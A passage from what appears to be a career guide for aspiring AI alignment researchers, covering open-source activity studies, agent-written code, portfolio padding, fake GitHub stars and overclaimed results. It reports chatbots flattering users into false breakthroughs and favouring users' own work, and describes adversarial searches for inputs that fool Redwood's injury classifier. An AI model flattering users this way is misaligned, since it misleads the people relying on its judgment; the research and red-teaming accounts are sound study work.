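Job movers made about 11.8% more commits than expected during those 15 months. The difference reached 24.5% between 10 and 14 months before the move, when people would be preparing applications, and then shrank. After the move, job movers were less active than the comparison group. An earlier draft of *Career Concerns As Public Good* (2024) put the overall increase at about 16%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

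For a typical developer, this increase isn't much work. The median job mover made 72 commits to solo projects over the whole study period. Even if all of them fell in the 15 months before the move, the increase would be fewer than nine commits.

The extra work went mostly into projects that nobody else had bookmarked or copied, and the increase was largest in the best-paid programming languages. People who joined the biggest technology companies showed no significant increase, and Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck suggest that these people usually have strong enough credentials already. People who moved to universities increased their activity more than average. This fits the idea that open code counts for more in research, though the economists call this evidence weak.

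The economists inferred job searches from user profiles, which people update irregularly and which the data captured only about every six months. Some job movers may have coded more because they were learning new skills or had lost interest in their old job. The study also does not show whether the extra commits got anyone hired. Still, it gives employers a reason not to read too much into a busy few months before an application, since many honest candidates will have gaps in their history before and after that period.

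### What a solo project leaves out

Solo projects are easy to credit to one person, but they leave out a lot of the job. Engineers at an AI company spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote and still rely on. They have to understand the code, change it without breaking anything, and persuade a colleague that the change is right. The probe project shows none of this, because its author chose the design and could rewrite everything without asking anyone.

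A change merged into somebody else's project has been judged acceptable by a person who will have to deal with the consequences if it's bad. On GitHub, the contributor submits the proposed change as a pull request. A maintainer of the project reads it, may ask for corrections, and merges it into the main code if satisfied. Alignment researchers share several tools that accept contributions, including Inspect, which UK AISI built for running evaluations.

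Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025), in *The Open Source Resume*, asked 20 American hiring managers what they would want in an ideal applicant for a first software job. Each manager signed an agreement to interview a set number of students, usually five, who met their criteria, which makes the answers more credible than most survey replies.

| Quality | Managers who wanted it | An example of the evidence they asked for |
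|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 17 | Six to ten solved issues of varying difficulty |
| Initiative | 14 | Fixing a problem nobody had asked the student to fix |
| Teamwork | 13 | Two pull requests where the student acted on criticism |
| Curiosity | 9 | Two pull requests that weigh different solutions |

An issue is a problem or request that someone has recorded on a project's page. A person working alone could show problem solving, initiative and curiosity in some form, but not that they had accepted criticism, because nobody had given them any.

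These were ordinary software jobs, and the managers promised interviews, not job offers. Saha and colleagues run a programme that trains students to contribute to open source, and they found managers through partner companies, meetups and their own contacts. Managers who like open source were probably more willing to take part. An alignment research team might also care more about one good experiment than about ten solved issues.

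A merged contribution can mean very little. Maintainers accept spelling corrections, and a candidate with 30 of those has mainly shown patience. The review discussion is usually more informative than the merge itself. If a maintainer pointed out a serious flaw and the candidate understood it and fixed it within two days, an employer can see roughly what working with them would be like.

Maintainers' judgments are also biased. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites studies in which pull request acceptance rates varied with the contributor's apparent gender and country, with reviewers favouring people from their own country. A rejected pull request is therefore weak evidence against the contributor, especially since maintainers also turn down good changes because they have other plans or no time.

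Ibrahim and Zaki studied the public records of about 908,000 people whose repositories publish packages, meaning code that other software can build on. They measured each person's success by how many other packages came to depend on their work. In the main analysis, a lasting personal factor explained only about a fifth of repeated success. The rest appeared to be momentum, in which one success makes another more likely for a while. The personal factor reflects visibility and position as well as skill, so they advise against reading it as ability.

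Even after five years, 63% of contributions had no other package depending on them, which should reassure someone whose tool has no users. An employer who wants to know whether that person can program will learn more from reading the tool's code than from its lack of users.

### When an agent wrote most of the code

Many repositories now contain code that an AI agent wrote, and a reader often can't tell how much. Some agents add their names to the commits they make, but users can turn this off. Git, the software that records the commit history, also lets people enter any author name and date. A history that doesn't name an agent therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

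The twenty-minute checks have lost some of their value as evidence of programming skill, because a coding agent will produce tidy folders, a list of exact library versions and 40 tests when asked, and often without being asked. The checks still help a reader decide whether to believe the result.

A clean run is still as informative about the result as it was before, because code that scores 83 out of 100 on a proper split does so whoever wrote it. But the run doesn't show whether the author would have noticed a wrong split, which matters more to a team that expects its researchers to direct agents.

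Authors can answer part of it by keeping a short log of their decisions in the repository. The best entries describe a choice that affected the result. The author of the probe project might write:

> The agent split the balanced statements at random, and the new probe scored 96 out of 100. That seemed too good. Most test statements had all three partners in the training data, so I told it to keep each group together. The score fell to 83.

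An employer learns more from these four sentences than from the 40 tests. The candidate doubted a result they must have liked, found the reason and accepted a lower score. A reviewer can also check the story by running the commit before the correction to see whether it gives 96.

An agent could invent the entry and, with more work, a matching history. The log is therefore most useful when the employer also discusses it with the candidate. Rereading it beforehand helps honest candidates remember why they did what they did.

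Some managers in ordinary software told Saha and colleagues that they wanted students to explain their reasoning. One asked for two pull requests in which the student described several possible solutions, ideally with an argument for the best one. Another wanted the student to explain how they had tracked down a complicated bug, in a blog post, a video or the pull request itself.

The README should also state who did what. For example, "An agent wrote the plotting code and most of the tests. I designed the statements, chose the baseline and checked every line that splits the data" lets an interviewer open the file and ask about those lines. "I used AI tools" tells a reader almost nothing, because it's true of nearly everyone. The candidate should only claim to have checked every line if it's true, because someone who makes that claim and then can't explain one of the lines will look worse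 than someone who admitted that they hadn't read the plotting code.

Nobody has measured whether employers reward or punish this kind of disclosure. A traditional engineering manager might hold it against a candidate, while a team that uses agents all day would probably find it odd to leave out.

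## Does publishing more help?

Publishing more helps candidates mostly by giving them practice. It does much less to impress employers, who will probably open only one or two links.

### Practice: the best of ten attempts

The same person's projects vary in quality, so the more projects someone does, the better their best one should be. The table shows how many standard deviations above a candidate's average their best project should be, assuming the quality of their projects follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

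| Projects | If they are independent | If they share half their variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 |

The last column is for projects that share something that could turn out well or badly, such as a method. Ten such projects are slightly worse than five unrelated ones. Either way, extra projects soon stop helping much. With unrelated projects, going from one to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, but going from five to ten adds only 0.38.

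Candidates also have to recognise their best project. If their own ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, their favourite of ten will on average be only 0.77 standard deviations above their average, half the figure in the table. Rushing can also cancel the benefit of publishing more. Someone with three months could do one careful project or five quick ones, but if hurrying lowers average quality by more than 1.16 standard deviations, the best quick project will probably be worse than the careful one.

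The table leaves out learning, which is the main reason to practise. If each project were on average 0.2 standard deviations better than the one before (an invented figure), the tenth would be 1.8 standard deviations better than the first, a bigger gain than picking the luckiest of ten projects.

In 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He says they shouldn't worry about choosing the best project or producing anything public at this stage, but should spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. If a project turns up something interesting, writing it up is a bonus. They should then work in sprints of one or two weeks, drop a project by default unless it looks really promising, and publish the ones that go well. Somebody who follows this plan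 might do eight projects and publish two.

Nanda himself once did almost the opposite, challenging himself to write a blog post every day for a month. He told 80,000 Hours that he is a perfectionist and that the challenge got him over his reluctance to do things. He credits it with helping him produce some of the public work that built up his field. Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes that the posts themselves helped seed the field.

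Throwaway projects are for people who can't do research yet, while daily posts are for people who have something to publish but keep putting it off. Nanda warns in the same interview that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. Copying his month of daily posts would probably help a candidate with six unpublished drafts, but not one with 40 hurried posts. His story is also just one case, and podcasts rarely invite people who posted daily without success.

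### Display: which link does the reviewer open?

Suppose a candidate lists one strong write-up and four weak ones, and a reviewer opens one at random. The reviewer has a 20% chance of seeing the strong one, or 40% if they open two. If the candidate adds five more weak write-ups, the chance of seeing the strong one when opening only one falls to 10%. If the candidate instead removes all the weak ones, it rises to 100%, even though the candidate has done the same research.

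Putting the strong piece first helps nearly as much as deleting the others. If it comes first in the list of five, and 80% of reviewers open the first link while the rest choose one at random, 84% will see it. Nanda gives similar advice about emails to strangers. He assumes the recipient is busy and could stop reading at any point, so the most impressive facts should come early and the details can go in a linked document.

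A link to a whole blog or GitHub profile leaves the reader to choose what to look at. GitHub partly solves this by letting users pin up to six repositories to the top of their profile, but a link to the best project is safer.

Employers know that candidates choose what to show. The best of ten projects by one researcher can be as good as a typical project by someone 1.5 standard deviations better, and an employer who sees only that project can't tell the two people apart. A second strong project is therefore much more useful than a fifth mediocre one, because it makes luck a less likely explanation.

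### Do weak pieces make a strong one look worse?

A reviewer who glances at all five pieces may think less of the strong one because the other four are weaker. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies of a similar effect. Presenters included all the favourable information they had, as if evaluators would add it up, but evaluators behaved more as if they were averaging it. In one study, presenters paid extra to make a bundle of products look more expensive, and evaluators thought the bundle was worth less as a result.

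If a reviewer would give the strong write-up nine out of ten and each of the four weak ones five, the full list scores higher when the reviewer adds the scores, with 29 against nine for the strong write-up alone. But if the reviewer averages them, the full list gets 5.8, and the candidate would do better to send only the strong one.

*Top 10 reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) found the same pattern in four studies of real campaigns. Government agencies and non-profits had padded their lists of reasons to stop smoking, vote or exercise with weaker ones, and shorter lists of only the strong reasons were more persuasive.

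Those two papers share two authors, and a test by other researchers gave mixed results. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, people read a politician's case for renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would save energy, and the weak ones included replacing broken terrace tiles. Adding three weak arguments to the strong one raised average support from 3.88 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, about a railway line, adding weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47.

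Obermaier and Koch suspect that the weak arguments for the cultural centre weren't weak enough. People rated the strong argument only 0.78 points above them, while the gap for the railway was 1.31 points. From all four experiments, they conclude that moderately strong arguments add to a strong one and clearly weak ones detract from it. That is plausible, but the railway result is shaky. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08, and Obermaier and Koch used a more lenient test.

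A related effect has replicated better. When people judge options one at a time, they sometimes value a smaller one more highly than a larger one. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, reports repeating three of the original studies with 403 people. All three repeats supported the effect, which was larger than in the original in one (0.99 standard deviations, up from 0.70) and smaller in the other two (0.32, down from 0.74, and 0.76, down from 0.97).

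People who can compare the two options side by side are expected to prefer the larger one, though the replication supported this less strongly. If this is true, candidates are badly placed to judge their own lists. A candidate deciding whether to add a fifth link can compare the CV with and without it and may well prefer the longer version, but the employer sees only one version.

None of these experiments involved research portfolios. An alignment researcher might easily forgive a clumsy post from two years ago, or even be pleased to see how much the candidate has improved. Still, the evidence gives candidates some reason to leave out work they know is weak, but little reason to leave out a decent second project.

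### What karma, stars and streaks count

Most numbers attached to public work are weak signals of ability, because people can raise them without becoming better researchers. Calefato and colleagues compare such signals to a gym T-shirt, which even a weak person can wear.

An author's total karma increases with the number of posts. Forty posts with 15 points each add up to 600, three times as much as one excellent post with 200. The karma of a single post is more informative, but it still depends on how many people saw the post and whether they liked the topic. The number of preprints on a CV depends partly on how the author divides the work, since one set of experiments can become one long paper or three short ones.

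People can also buy GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at around the same times. The study found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run a campaign to get them. In the worst month, July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run such a campaign.

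He and colleagues couldn't prove that any particular star was fake. But 90% of the repositories they flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, so their method probably works fairly well. Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among the flagged repositories that survived and that they examined, the largest category after spam and malware was AI, including many repositories for academic papers.

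Earlier reports mention job applicants who buy stars, but this study doesn't show how common they are. It only counts a campaign if a repository gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, so it would also miss most small cases, such as an applicant who persuaded 30 friends to star a project.

Buying stars doesn't seem to work for long. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% more for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, repositories with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. These are only correlations, and people who buy stars may also run worse projects. The figure for real stars matters more to honest candidates because it suggests that a project noticed early keeps getting noticed, whether or not it is better than others.

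A commit streak is the number of days in a row on which someone contributed code. Every GitHub profile displayed the user's current and longest streaks until May 2016, when GitHub removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) examines what developers did after the removal. It covers 433,138 developers who had made at least 100 commits and whose location was known. The location was needed because streaks depend on the local time zone.

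Long streaks became much rarer after the change. Of the streaks of at least 14 days that began in the first ten weeks of 2016, 4.4% lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% for the same weeks of 2017. During streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with exactly one contribution fell from 36% in the year before the change to 32% in the year after. Before the change, that share was above 40% near the end of long streaks, which suggests that people were contributing just to keep the streak going. Weekend work fell only slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0% of all contributions among people with streaks of at least 20 days.

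Comparing one year with the next can pick up other changes, but the number of ongoing streaks also dropped right after GitHub removed the streak counters. Moldon and colleagues doubt that the single contributions were very useful, though they didn't measure quality. Profiles still have a calendar that shades each day by activity, so users can still try to keep a streak going. An employer impressed by an unbroken year of shaded squares may be seeing only a habit of making one small fix a day.

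### How much of success is luck?

Ibrahim and Zaki's study of open-source packages suggests caution about treating one big hit as good evidence of ability, which it would be if success depended mostly on the person. Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at when each person's most widely used work came. In 12,270 careers, it came on average 54.8% of the way through the person's list of works. Completely random timing would give 56.2%, which is above half because the last work counts as 100%. The timing is therefore very nearly random, with a slight lean towards early works.

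Ibrahim and Zaki's main estimate is that a fifth of repeated success comes from the person, but this figure is uncertain because they used estimates to fill a gap in the records between January 2020 and August 2022. When they left out the affected measurements, the personal share rose to about 35% in one half of their sample and 100% in the other. Some people reliably produce more successful packages, but the study doesn't establish how much of the rest comes from one success leading to another.

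A record is easier to judge when it contains more works. Ibrahim and Zaki split each career at random into two halves and checked whether success in one half predicted success in the other. The correlation was 0.29 for people with at least three works and 0.53 for those with at least ten. They therefore advise judging a profile by its consistency across many works, not by the size or date of one hit.

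A reviewer with five minutes can't follow that advice, though it is sensible for someone with an afternoon. Most self-taught candidates also don't have ten finished projects. And a widely used package isn't the same as good alignment research, which may interest only a few dozen readers.

### The case for posting often

The biggest advantage of posting often is probably feedback. A candidate who works alone for six months can repeat the same mistake in every experiment, when a commenter might have pointed it out after the first. Feedback also helps candidates learn which of their projects is best, so they can choose what to show. But many posts by newcomers get no useful comments. Two people who agree to read each other's drafts may benefit more than they would from posting every week.

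Frequent posting also gives a candidate more chances to be noticed. If each post had an independent 5% chance of reaching a wide audience, the chance of at least one doing so would be 40% with ten posts and 79% with 30. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a topic that doesn't interest readers in one post probably won't interest them in the next. A post can also bring its author useful contacts.

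Regular posts can also show persistence, and 12 spread over a year are better evidence of it than 12 in the two weeks before a deadline. But the streak study is a reason not to read much into regularity alone. A post in which the author returns to their own result from four months earlier, tests it properly and corrects it shows persistence more convincingly than another 12 posts on new topics.

Candidates can get most of these benefits without asking an employer to read everything. They can post rough work often, label it as rough, and put only the best two or three pieces on the CV, with a sentence on what each one found. The other posts can stay online for anyone who wants to read more.

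## What can go wrong when weak or overclaimed results are posted?

Most weak posts do little harm to the people who write them, because few people read them and employers are unlikely to open them. Claiming more than the evidence supports, or taking credit for someone else's work, is riskier.

| Kind of post | Example | What an employer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Honest weak work | The author tries a known method on one small model and reports that it did little | The author needs more practice |
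| Honest error | A bug makes some results wrong, and the author fixes them when a reader notices | Depends on the bug and on how the author replied |
| Overclaiming | The author tests one model and announces a finding about all of them | The author can't judge evidence, or won't report it straight |
| Misrepresented authorship | The author presents a colleague's or an AI agent's decisions as their own | The author is dishonest |

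The last column is a judgement based on what interviewers and mentors say, since nobody has measured how alignment employers react to each kind.

People who overclaim often believe what they write. Nanda warns MATS applicants that interpretability is hard and that researchers easily trick themselves. He has also noticed that newcomers often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. An employer who reads an inflated claim can't tell whether its author was fooled or exaggerating.

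Candidates who use an AI agent misrepresent their work when they claim to have made choices that the agent made, or to have checked code they never read, not simply by using the agent. The same problem existed before agents. Hobbhahn warns against joining lots of projects for visibility without contributing much, because future colleagues will notice the missing skills.

### From a question about skill to one about honesty

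Suppose a candidate claims in a write-up that their method catches 95% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A specialist will immediately want to know how many harmless prompts the method also blocks and whether a simple list of suspicious words would do as well, but the write-up doesn't include either result.

In the interview, the specialist asks how the word list performed. If the candidate says they didn't think to try it, that is a common skill gap in first projects, and a new colleague can learn to run baselines fairly quickly. If the candidate insists that the comparison is unnecessary, the specialist will start to worry about what they would be like to work with.

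The worst answer is that the candidate knew the word list caught 94% and hid this from readers. The specialist then has to wonder about everything else on the CV, including claims that are hard to check, such as who did most of the work on a joint paper. The omission turns a mediocre project into a reason to reject someone who might otherwise have been good enough.

Hobbhahn found expertise much harder to fake in interviews than expected. A well-chosen question soon reveals the limit of what a candidate knows, and Hobbhahn thinks it would be very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one. Interviewers also have far more practice at interviews than candidates do. Most employers treat dishonesty as a serious warning sign, and Hobbhahn suspects that AI safety organisations mind it even more.

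Interviewers only know about the exaggerations they catch, though. One who caught 10 and missed 30 would believe they had caught them all. Hobbhahn says it is only a best guess that lying rarely helps candidates, and was writing in 2023, when candidates had less help from AI. The guess is most convincing for claims about research, because the interviewer can keep asking for details.

Hobbhahn advises candidates to commit to honesty before they start applying, because someone who badly wants a job or panics during an interview will be tempted to cheat a little. Honesty here also means not understating what they can do.

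Nanda says he thinks poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are. A candidate who inflates a modest finding to impress someone like him is therefore likely to make a bad impression.

### The cost to other people

False results also waste the time of people who believe them. If five newcomers each spend a month extending the jailbreak method before finding that it is no better than a word list, the field has lost five months of work to a project that may have taken three weeks. Some of them will blame their own code and give up without publishing anything, so a sixth person may start on the same idea.

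Weak or overclaimed results could do more harm in alignment than in some other fields, because other people may rely on a safety method. A team that trusts a faulty jailbreak filter might remove a slower check that worked. A beginner's blog post is unlikely to cause this, since a serious team would test the filter first, but the testing would still take time.

Overclaiming also makes it harder for other unknown authors to get experts' attention. An expert who has read ten emails about revolutionary discoveries and found nothing of value in them will probably skip the eleventh, which might be a sensible question from a good candidate.

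### False breakthroughs in long conversations with chatbots

Chatbots have made one kind of overclaiming much more common. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, September 2025) describes people who come to believe, over a long conversation with a chatbot, that they have made an important discovery. eggsyntax is a pseudonymous LessWrong author who has led research on whether language models can test scientific hypotheses.

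The typical person has never published peer-reviewed research in the field. The discovery is often in physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, or some combination of these. It tends to come with newly invented terms and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot has called the work important, and may have told the person that they aren't crazy, or even that their doubts are a sign that the idea is right.

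A self-taught alignment candidate can fit much of this description without having done anything wrong, because AI is one of the listed fields and few beginners have a peer-reviewed paper. eggsyntax sensibly presents the signs as a reason to check an idea, since most of them have no bearing on whether it is true.

Later research supports the general picture. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the 19 had developed new pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One said that a design the user had just described could be worth billions. Conversations tended to continue longer after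 such messages, although this is only a correlation.

The 19 people are an extreme group, and some had lost touch with reality in ways that have nothing to do with research. Moore and colleagues labeled the messages with a language model, which agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time in a checked sample. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model. So the 37.5% isn't a good estimate of the rate an ordinary candidate would see today, but it shows how much praise a person in trouble can receive.

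Even people who aren't gullible may fall for this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea with a mathematical model. The simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence, but gets all of it from a chatbot that is sometimes sycophantic, meaning that it picks whatever reply best supports the user's latest opinion.

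The user starts out undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. Each fact the chatbot mentions is 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Being 99% sure requires odds of 99 to 1, which the user reaches after hearing 12 more facts for a hypothesis than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial will count every flattering reply as evidence.

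Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false hypothesis. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did, because the chatbot kept supporting whichever view they happened to express first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users were misled than with the impartial chatbot.

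Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped, but some users still went wrong because it could choose which facts to mention. Making users aware that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped, but some still went wrong. This has happened to real people too. Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, suspected at one point that his chatbot was being sycophantic, but the spiral continued.

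The simulated users never ran an experiment or talked to anyone else, which is the model's main limitation as a description of research. This also suggests that a candidate who has checked an idea only by discussing it with the chatbot that helped produce it should get some evidence from elsewhere.

### Checking the idea outside the conversation

eggsyntax proposes three steps, starting with the cheapest.

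The first is to show a summary of the work to a strong language model that has never seen it, preferably from a new account with all memory and personalisation turned off. The user asks how valid and how new the work is, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this is real research or someone has been fooled. They don't reveal that the work is their own, because models give more favourable assessments when they know the user is the author. Users should decide how much weight to give the answer before they read it. If it is critical, they shouldn't take it back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

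The second step is to turn the idea into a specific, measurable prediction that other theories don't make, and to register it publicly before running an experiment that could prove it wrong. The third is to write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the registered prediction, and politely ask people for feedback. eggsyntax advises against telling readers at length how important the work is, because this makes them take it less seriously.

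In the comments on eggsyntax's post, readers who tried the first step reported mixed results. One submitted their own essay about ageing as a defence against cancer, which they considered a bit cranky. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty, pointing out that biologists had studied the idea for decades. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering when testing the prompt, and told another commenter that they planned to stop recommending Gemini.

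Another reader had a chatbot generate a long text, which the reader called slop and hadn't read in its final form. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays. The reader got a different verdict after prompting the model to filter out spam from cranks. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a verdict that changes with the wording of the prompt is weak evidence of quality. A specific objection, such as an earlier paper with the same result, is more useful because the candidate can check it.

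One commenter objected to the second step because plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis, or explains existing results without a new experiment. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse. The objection matters less for alignment candidates, since most of them do experiments anyway. Someone with a theoretical result needs a different test, such as having a computer check the proof or having someone who knows the mathematics read it.

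A third commenter, who works on AI research agents at a company called Coordinal, tells the agents to assume that any surprising result is a bug and to keep debugging until they find it. That is good advice for people too, though some surprising results are real.

eggsyntax says that an idea is right or wrong whatever produced it, so none of this is an argument against using AI for research. AI can also do far more real research now than it could in 2025. A lot of good work is now done with a chatbot's help, which makes false breakthroughs harder to dismiss at a glance.

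### Authors who corrected themselves

The best-documented correction in alignment comes from Redwood Research. In 2022 it trained a classifier to stop a language model from continuing stories with a sentence in which somebody gets hurt. Redwood wanted the classifier to be extremely reliable, as practice for preventing catastrophes. Staff and contractors searched for sentences that fooled the classifier, and Redwood trained it on those.

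Redwood's first post about its adversarial training project was upbeat. Contractors with special tools had needed 13 minutes to find each failure before the training and 26 minutes afterwards. One reader asked whether the project had really worked, since doubling the time seemed a small gain compared with the enormous improvement Redwood had hoped for.

In September 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) reported that the project had largely not succeeded. Training on the classifier's failures had not reduced its rate of random mistakes. A colleague took only about 40 minutes to write a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Redwood wrote that it regretted giving a "misleading impression" of what it had achieved, and added a note to the top of the original post.

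In Redwood's follow-up post, dmz explained that poor training choices could account for the results, so the project hadn't shown that the whole approach fails either. For example, contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat slit the day before, and Redwood had updated the model only once while collecting failures with its final tools. Anyone planning a similar project could learn from these details, which a bare apology would have left out.

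Readers reacted well. The correction earned 143 karma, almost exactly the same as the original post's 142. One commenter thought Redwood was now being too hard on itself. In a later review, habryka, who helps run LessWrong, praised it for not insisting on a positive story and had seen no similar mistake from Redwood since. (He had given feedback on a draft of the correction, so he wasn't a complete outsider.)

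Redwood was an established organisation that already had interested readers. An unknown candidate's correction may get two votes and no comments, but it can still help, because an employer who finds the original will find the correction with it.

Authors have little control over a post once it spreads. In June 2025, someone who wasn't a researcher put a joke paper on arXiv, with Claude as the main author, that attacked an Apple paper about AI reasoning. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, it went viral and people took it seriously, partly because some of its criticisms were right, including that one of Apple's test problems was impossible to solve.

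The joke's author later explained publicly that he had "messed up". He had thought the satire was obvious until a researcher told him that they regularly had to review conference submissions of about that quality. He had been open about Claude's role from the start, but readers still treated the paper as ordinary research. A later explanation reaches only some of the people who saw the original.

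Researchers correct many results before anyone else sees them. *Verified knowledge extraction from language models*, a LessWrong post, describes two methods of reading facts from a small model's internals that both looked clearly successful until the random baseline was allowed to search as widely as the real method had. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 features on 100 yes-or-no questions and keeps the best. Even if every feature's answers are independent coin flips, the best will get about 66 right. A single random feature would get about 50, so using one as the baseline would make luck look like a discovery.

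An author can be unusually candid about their results and still lose their audience because of how they wrote them up. *Five headlines that died* is mostly a list of conclusions its author had to abandon. The author spent a few weeks and about $13 of computing time on an idea about how models keep learning, and found that the experiment could never have tested it. According to the post, Claude drafted the text, caught some of the errors and made others. LessWrong's software automatically rejected the post under the forum's rule on AI writing.

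### Results that should stay private

A few results shouldn't be published even if they are correct and impressive. The clearest example is a working exploit, such as a prompt that reliably gets a widely used model to explain how to make a weapon. Anyone can copy the prompt, and an employer who works on safety is likely to see publishing it as poor judgement.

Computer security researchers usually tell the developer first and give them time to fix the problem. Afterwards, the candidate can often publish the general lesson without the prompt. If the developer agrees, the candidate can also say on a CV that they reported a serious weakness and that the developer confirmed it. Confirmation from the developer's security team is better evidence than a popular post because someone with relevant expertise has checked the claim.

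Candidates should also keep confidential material from a previous employer or fellowship private. If they publish it to impress a prospective employer, that employer has a good reason not to share its own confidential information with them.

### Is it safer not to post?

These warnings could do more harm than the posts themselves. Someone who reads them and waits until their work is perfect may never publish, and so miss the feedback and contacts that could have improved it. Nanda thinks people generally overestimate how good a project has to be before it is worth turning into a preprint or workshop paper.

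A rough calculation supports this for honest weak work. Suppose a candidate applies for ten jobs with a 5% chance of getting each, or 0.5 offers on average. If they publish a weak post, and one of the ten employers notices it and becomes half as likely to hire them, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The experience makes up for this if it raises their chance at each job from 5% to about 5.3%.

The result is very different for an overclaimed post at the top of the CV. If half the employers notice the overclaim and reject the candidate, the average falls to 0.25, and the candidate would have to double their chance at each job to make up for it. All these figures are invented, but the contrast should hold for any reasonable figures, because employers are more likely to see a post at the top of a CV and to react strongly to an inflated claim.

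The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of posting, since candidates learn most from doing the project, which they could do in private. Those who don't post mainly miss out on comments and contacts, and many first posts attract neither. LessWrong also keeps a public page of rejected posts with the reasons for rejection, so a failed first attempt may stay visible, though few employers will go looking for it.

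In a comment on eggsyntax's post, a reader recalls feeling crushed and humiliated on finding the warning while deep in a project that matched its description. They kept working, but with constant dread. The experts they wrote to never replied, and they didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good. They eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would at least have to evaluate it.

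The reader warns that people with sensible ideas may give up. The reader's own case is hard to interpret, because nobody had yet judged their ideas and their stated reason for not posting sounds more like fear of losing credit than fear of embarrassment. But they had worked for months without an informed opinion from anyone, and an ordinary, modest post might have gotten them one.

The fear makes much more sense for grand claims than for small ones. Often the experiments don't need to change. Whoever developed the jailbreak method could run the word list in an afternoon, report 95% against 94%, and have a respectable small post.

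### Limiting the damage

LessWrong authors often begin a post with an "epistemic status", a statement of how confident they are in it. Redwood's correction labels one part "quick analysis" and another "informed speculation", so readers know which to trust more. *Verified knowledge extraction from language models* is more specific. It names the single model and the six types of fact tested, and separates the claim its authors consider solid from one they aren't yet making. A statement like this takes five minutes to write, but it won't make up for an exaggerated title, because many people see only the title.

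Candidates should also ask someone to read the draft before they post it. A vague request for feedback tends to get a polite answer, so a better question is what simpler explanation could produce the same result. Nanda suggests that people who find publishing intimidating start by sharing a private document with a few friends or collaborators. Candidates who don't know anyone suitable can ask a language model, presenting the draft as a stranger's work.

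If a result turns out to be wrong, the author should put a dated note at the top of the post saying what was wrong, who found it and what is still true. For example:

> Correction, 12 March: a reader pointed out that we never compared our method with a word list. The word list catches 94% of jailbreaks and our method catches 95%, so we no longer think our method is a useful improvement.

Quietly editing the numbers in a post makes matters worse, since people who read the first version won't know anything changed, and someone who compares the two may suspect a cover-up. Deleting the post causes similar problems if others have already linked to it. On arXiv, authors can replace or withdraw a paper, but earlier versions stay readable.

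The candidate then has to correct the claim everywhere else it appears, including the repository's README and the CV. If the main finding no longer holds, the project should usually come off the CV, unless the correction is good work that the candidate would be happy to discuss. If an employer is already considering an application that includes the claim, the candidate should send a short email with the corrected result before the interview.

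## How does public work compare with degrees, references and work tests?

No alignment employer has published figures that would settle whether a portfolio, a degree, a reference or a test result best predicts how well a candidate will do the job. Psychologists have compared most of these kinds of evidence in other jobs. The closest thing to a portfolio that they have studied predicts performance fairly well, but only when trained people score it by fixed rules.

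### What a correlation is worth to an employer

Predictive validity is how well a selection score predicts later performance in the job. *Designing an Assessment Strategy*, a guide from OPM, the agency that oversees US government hiring, describes the correlation between the two as the most common way to measure it. At a correlation of 0 the score is useless to the employer, and at 1 it would rank all applicants perfectly.

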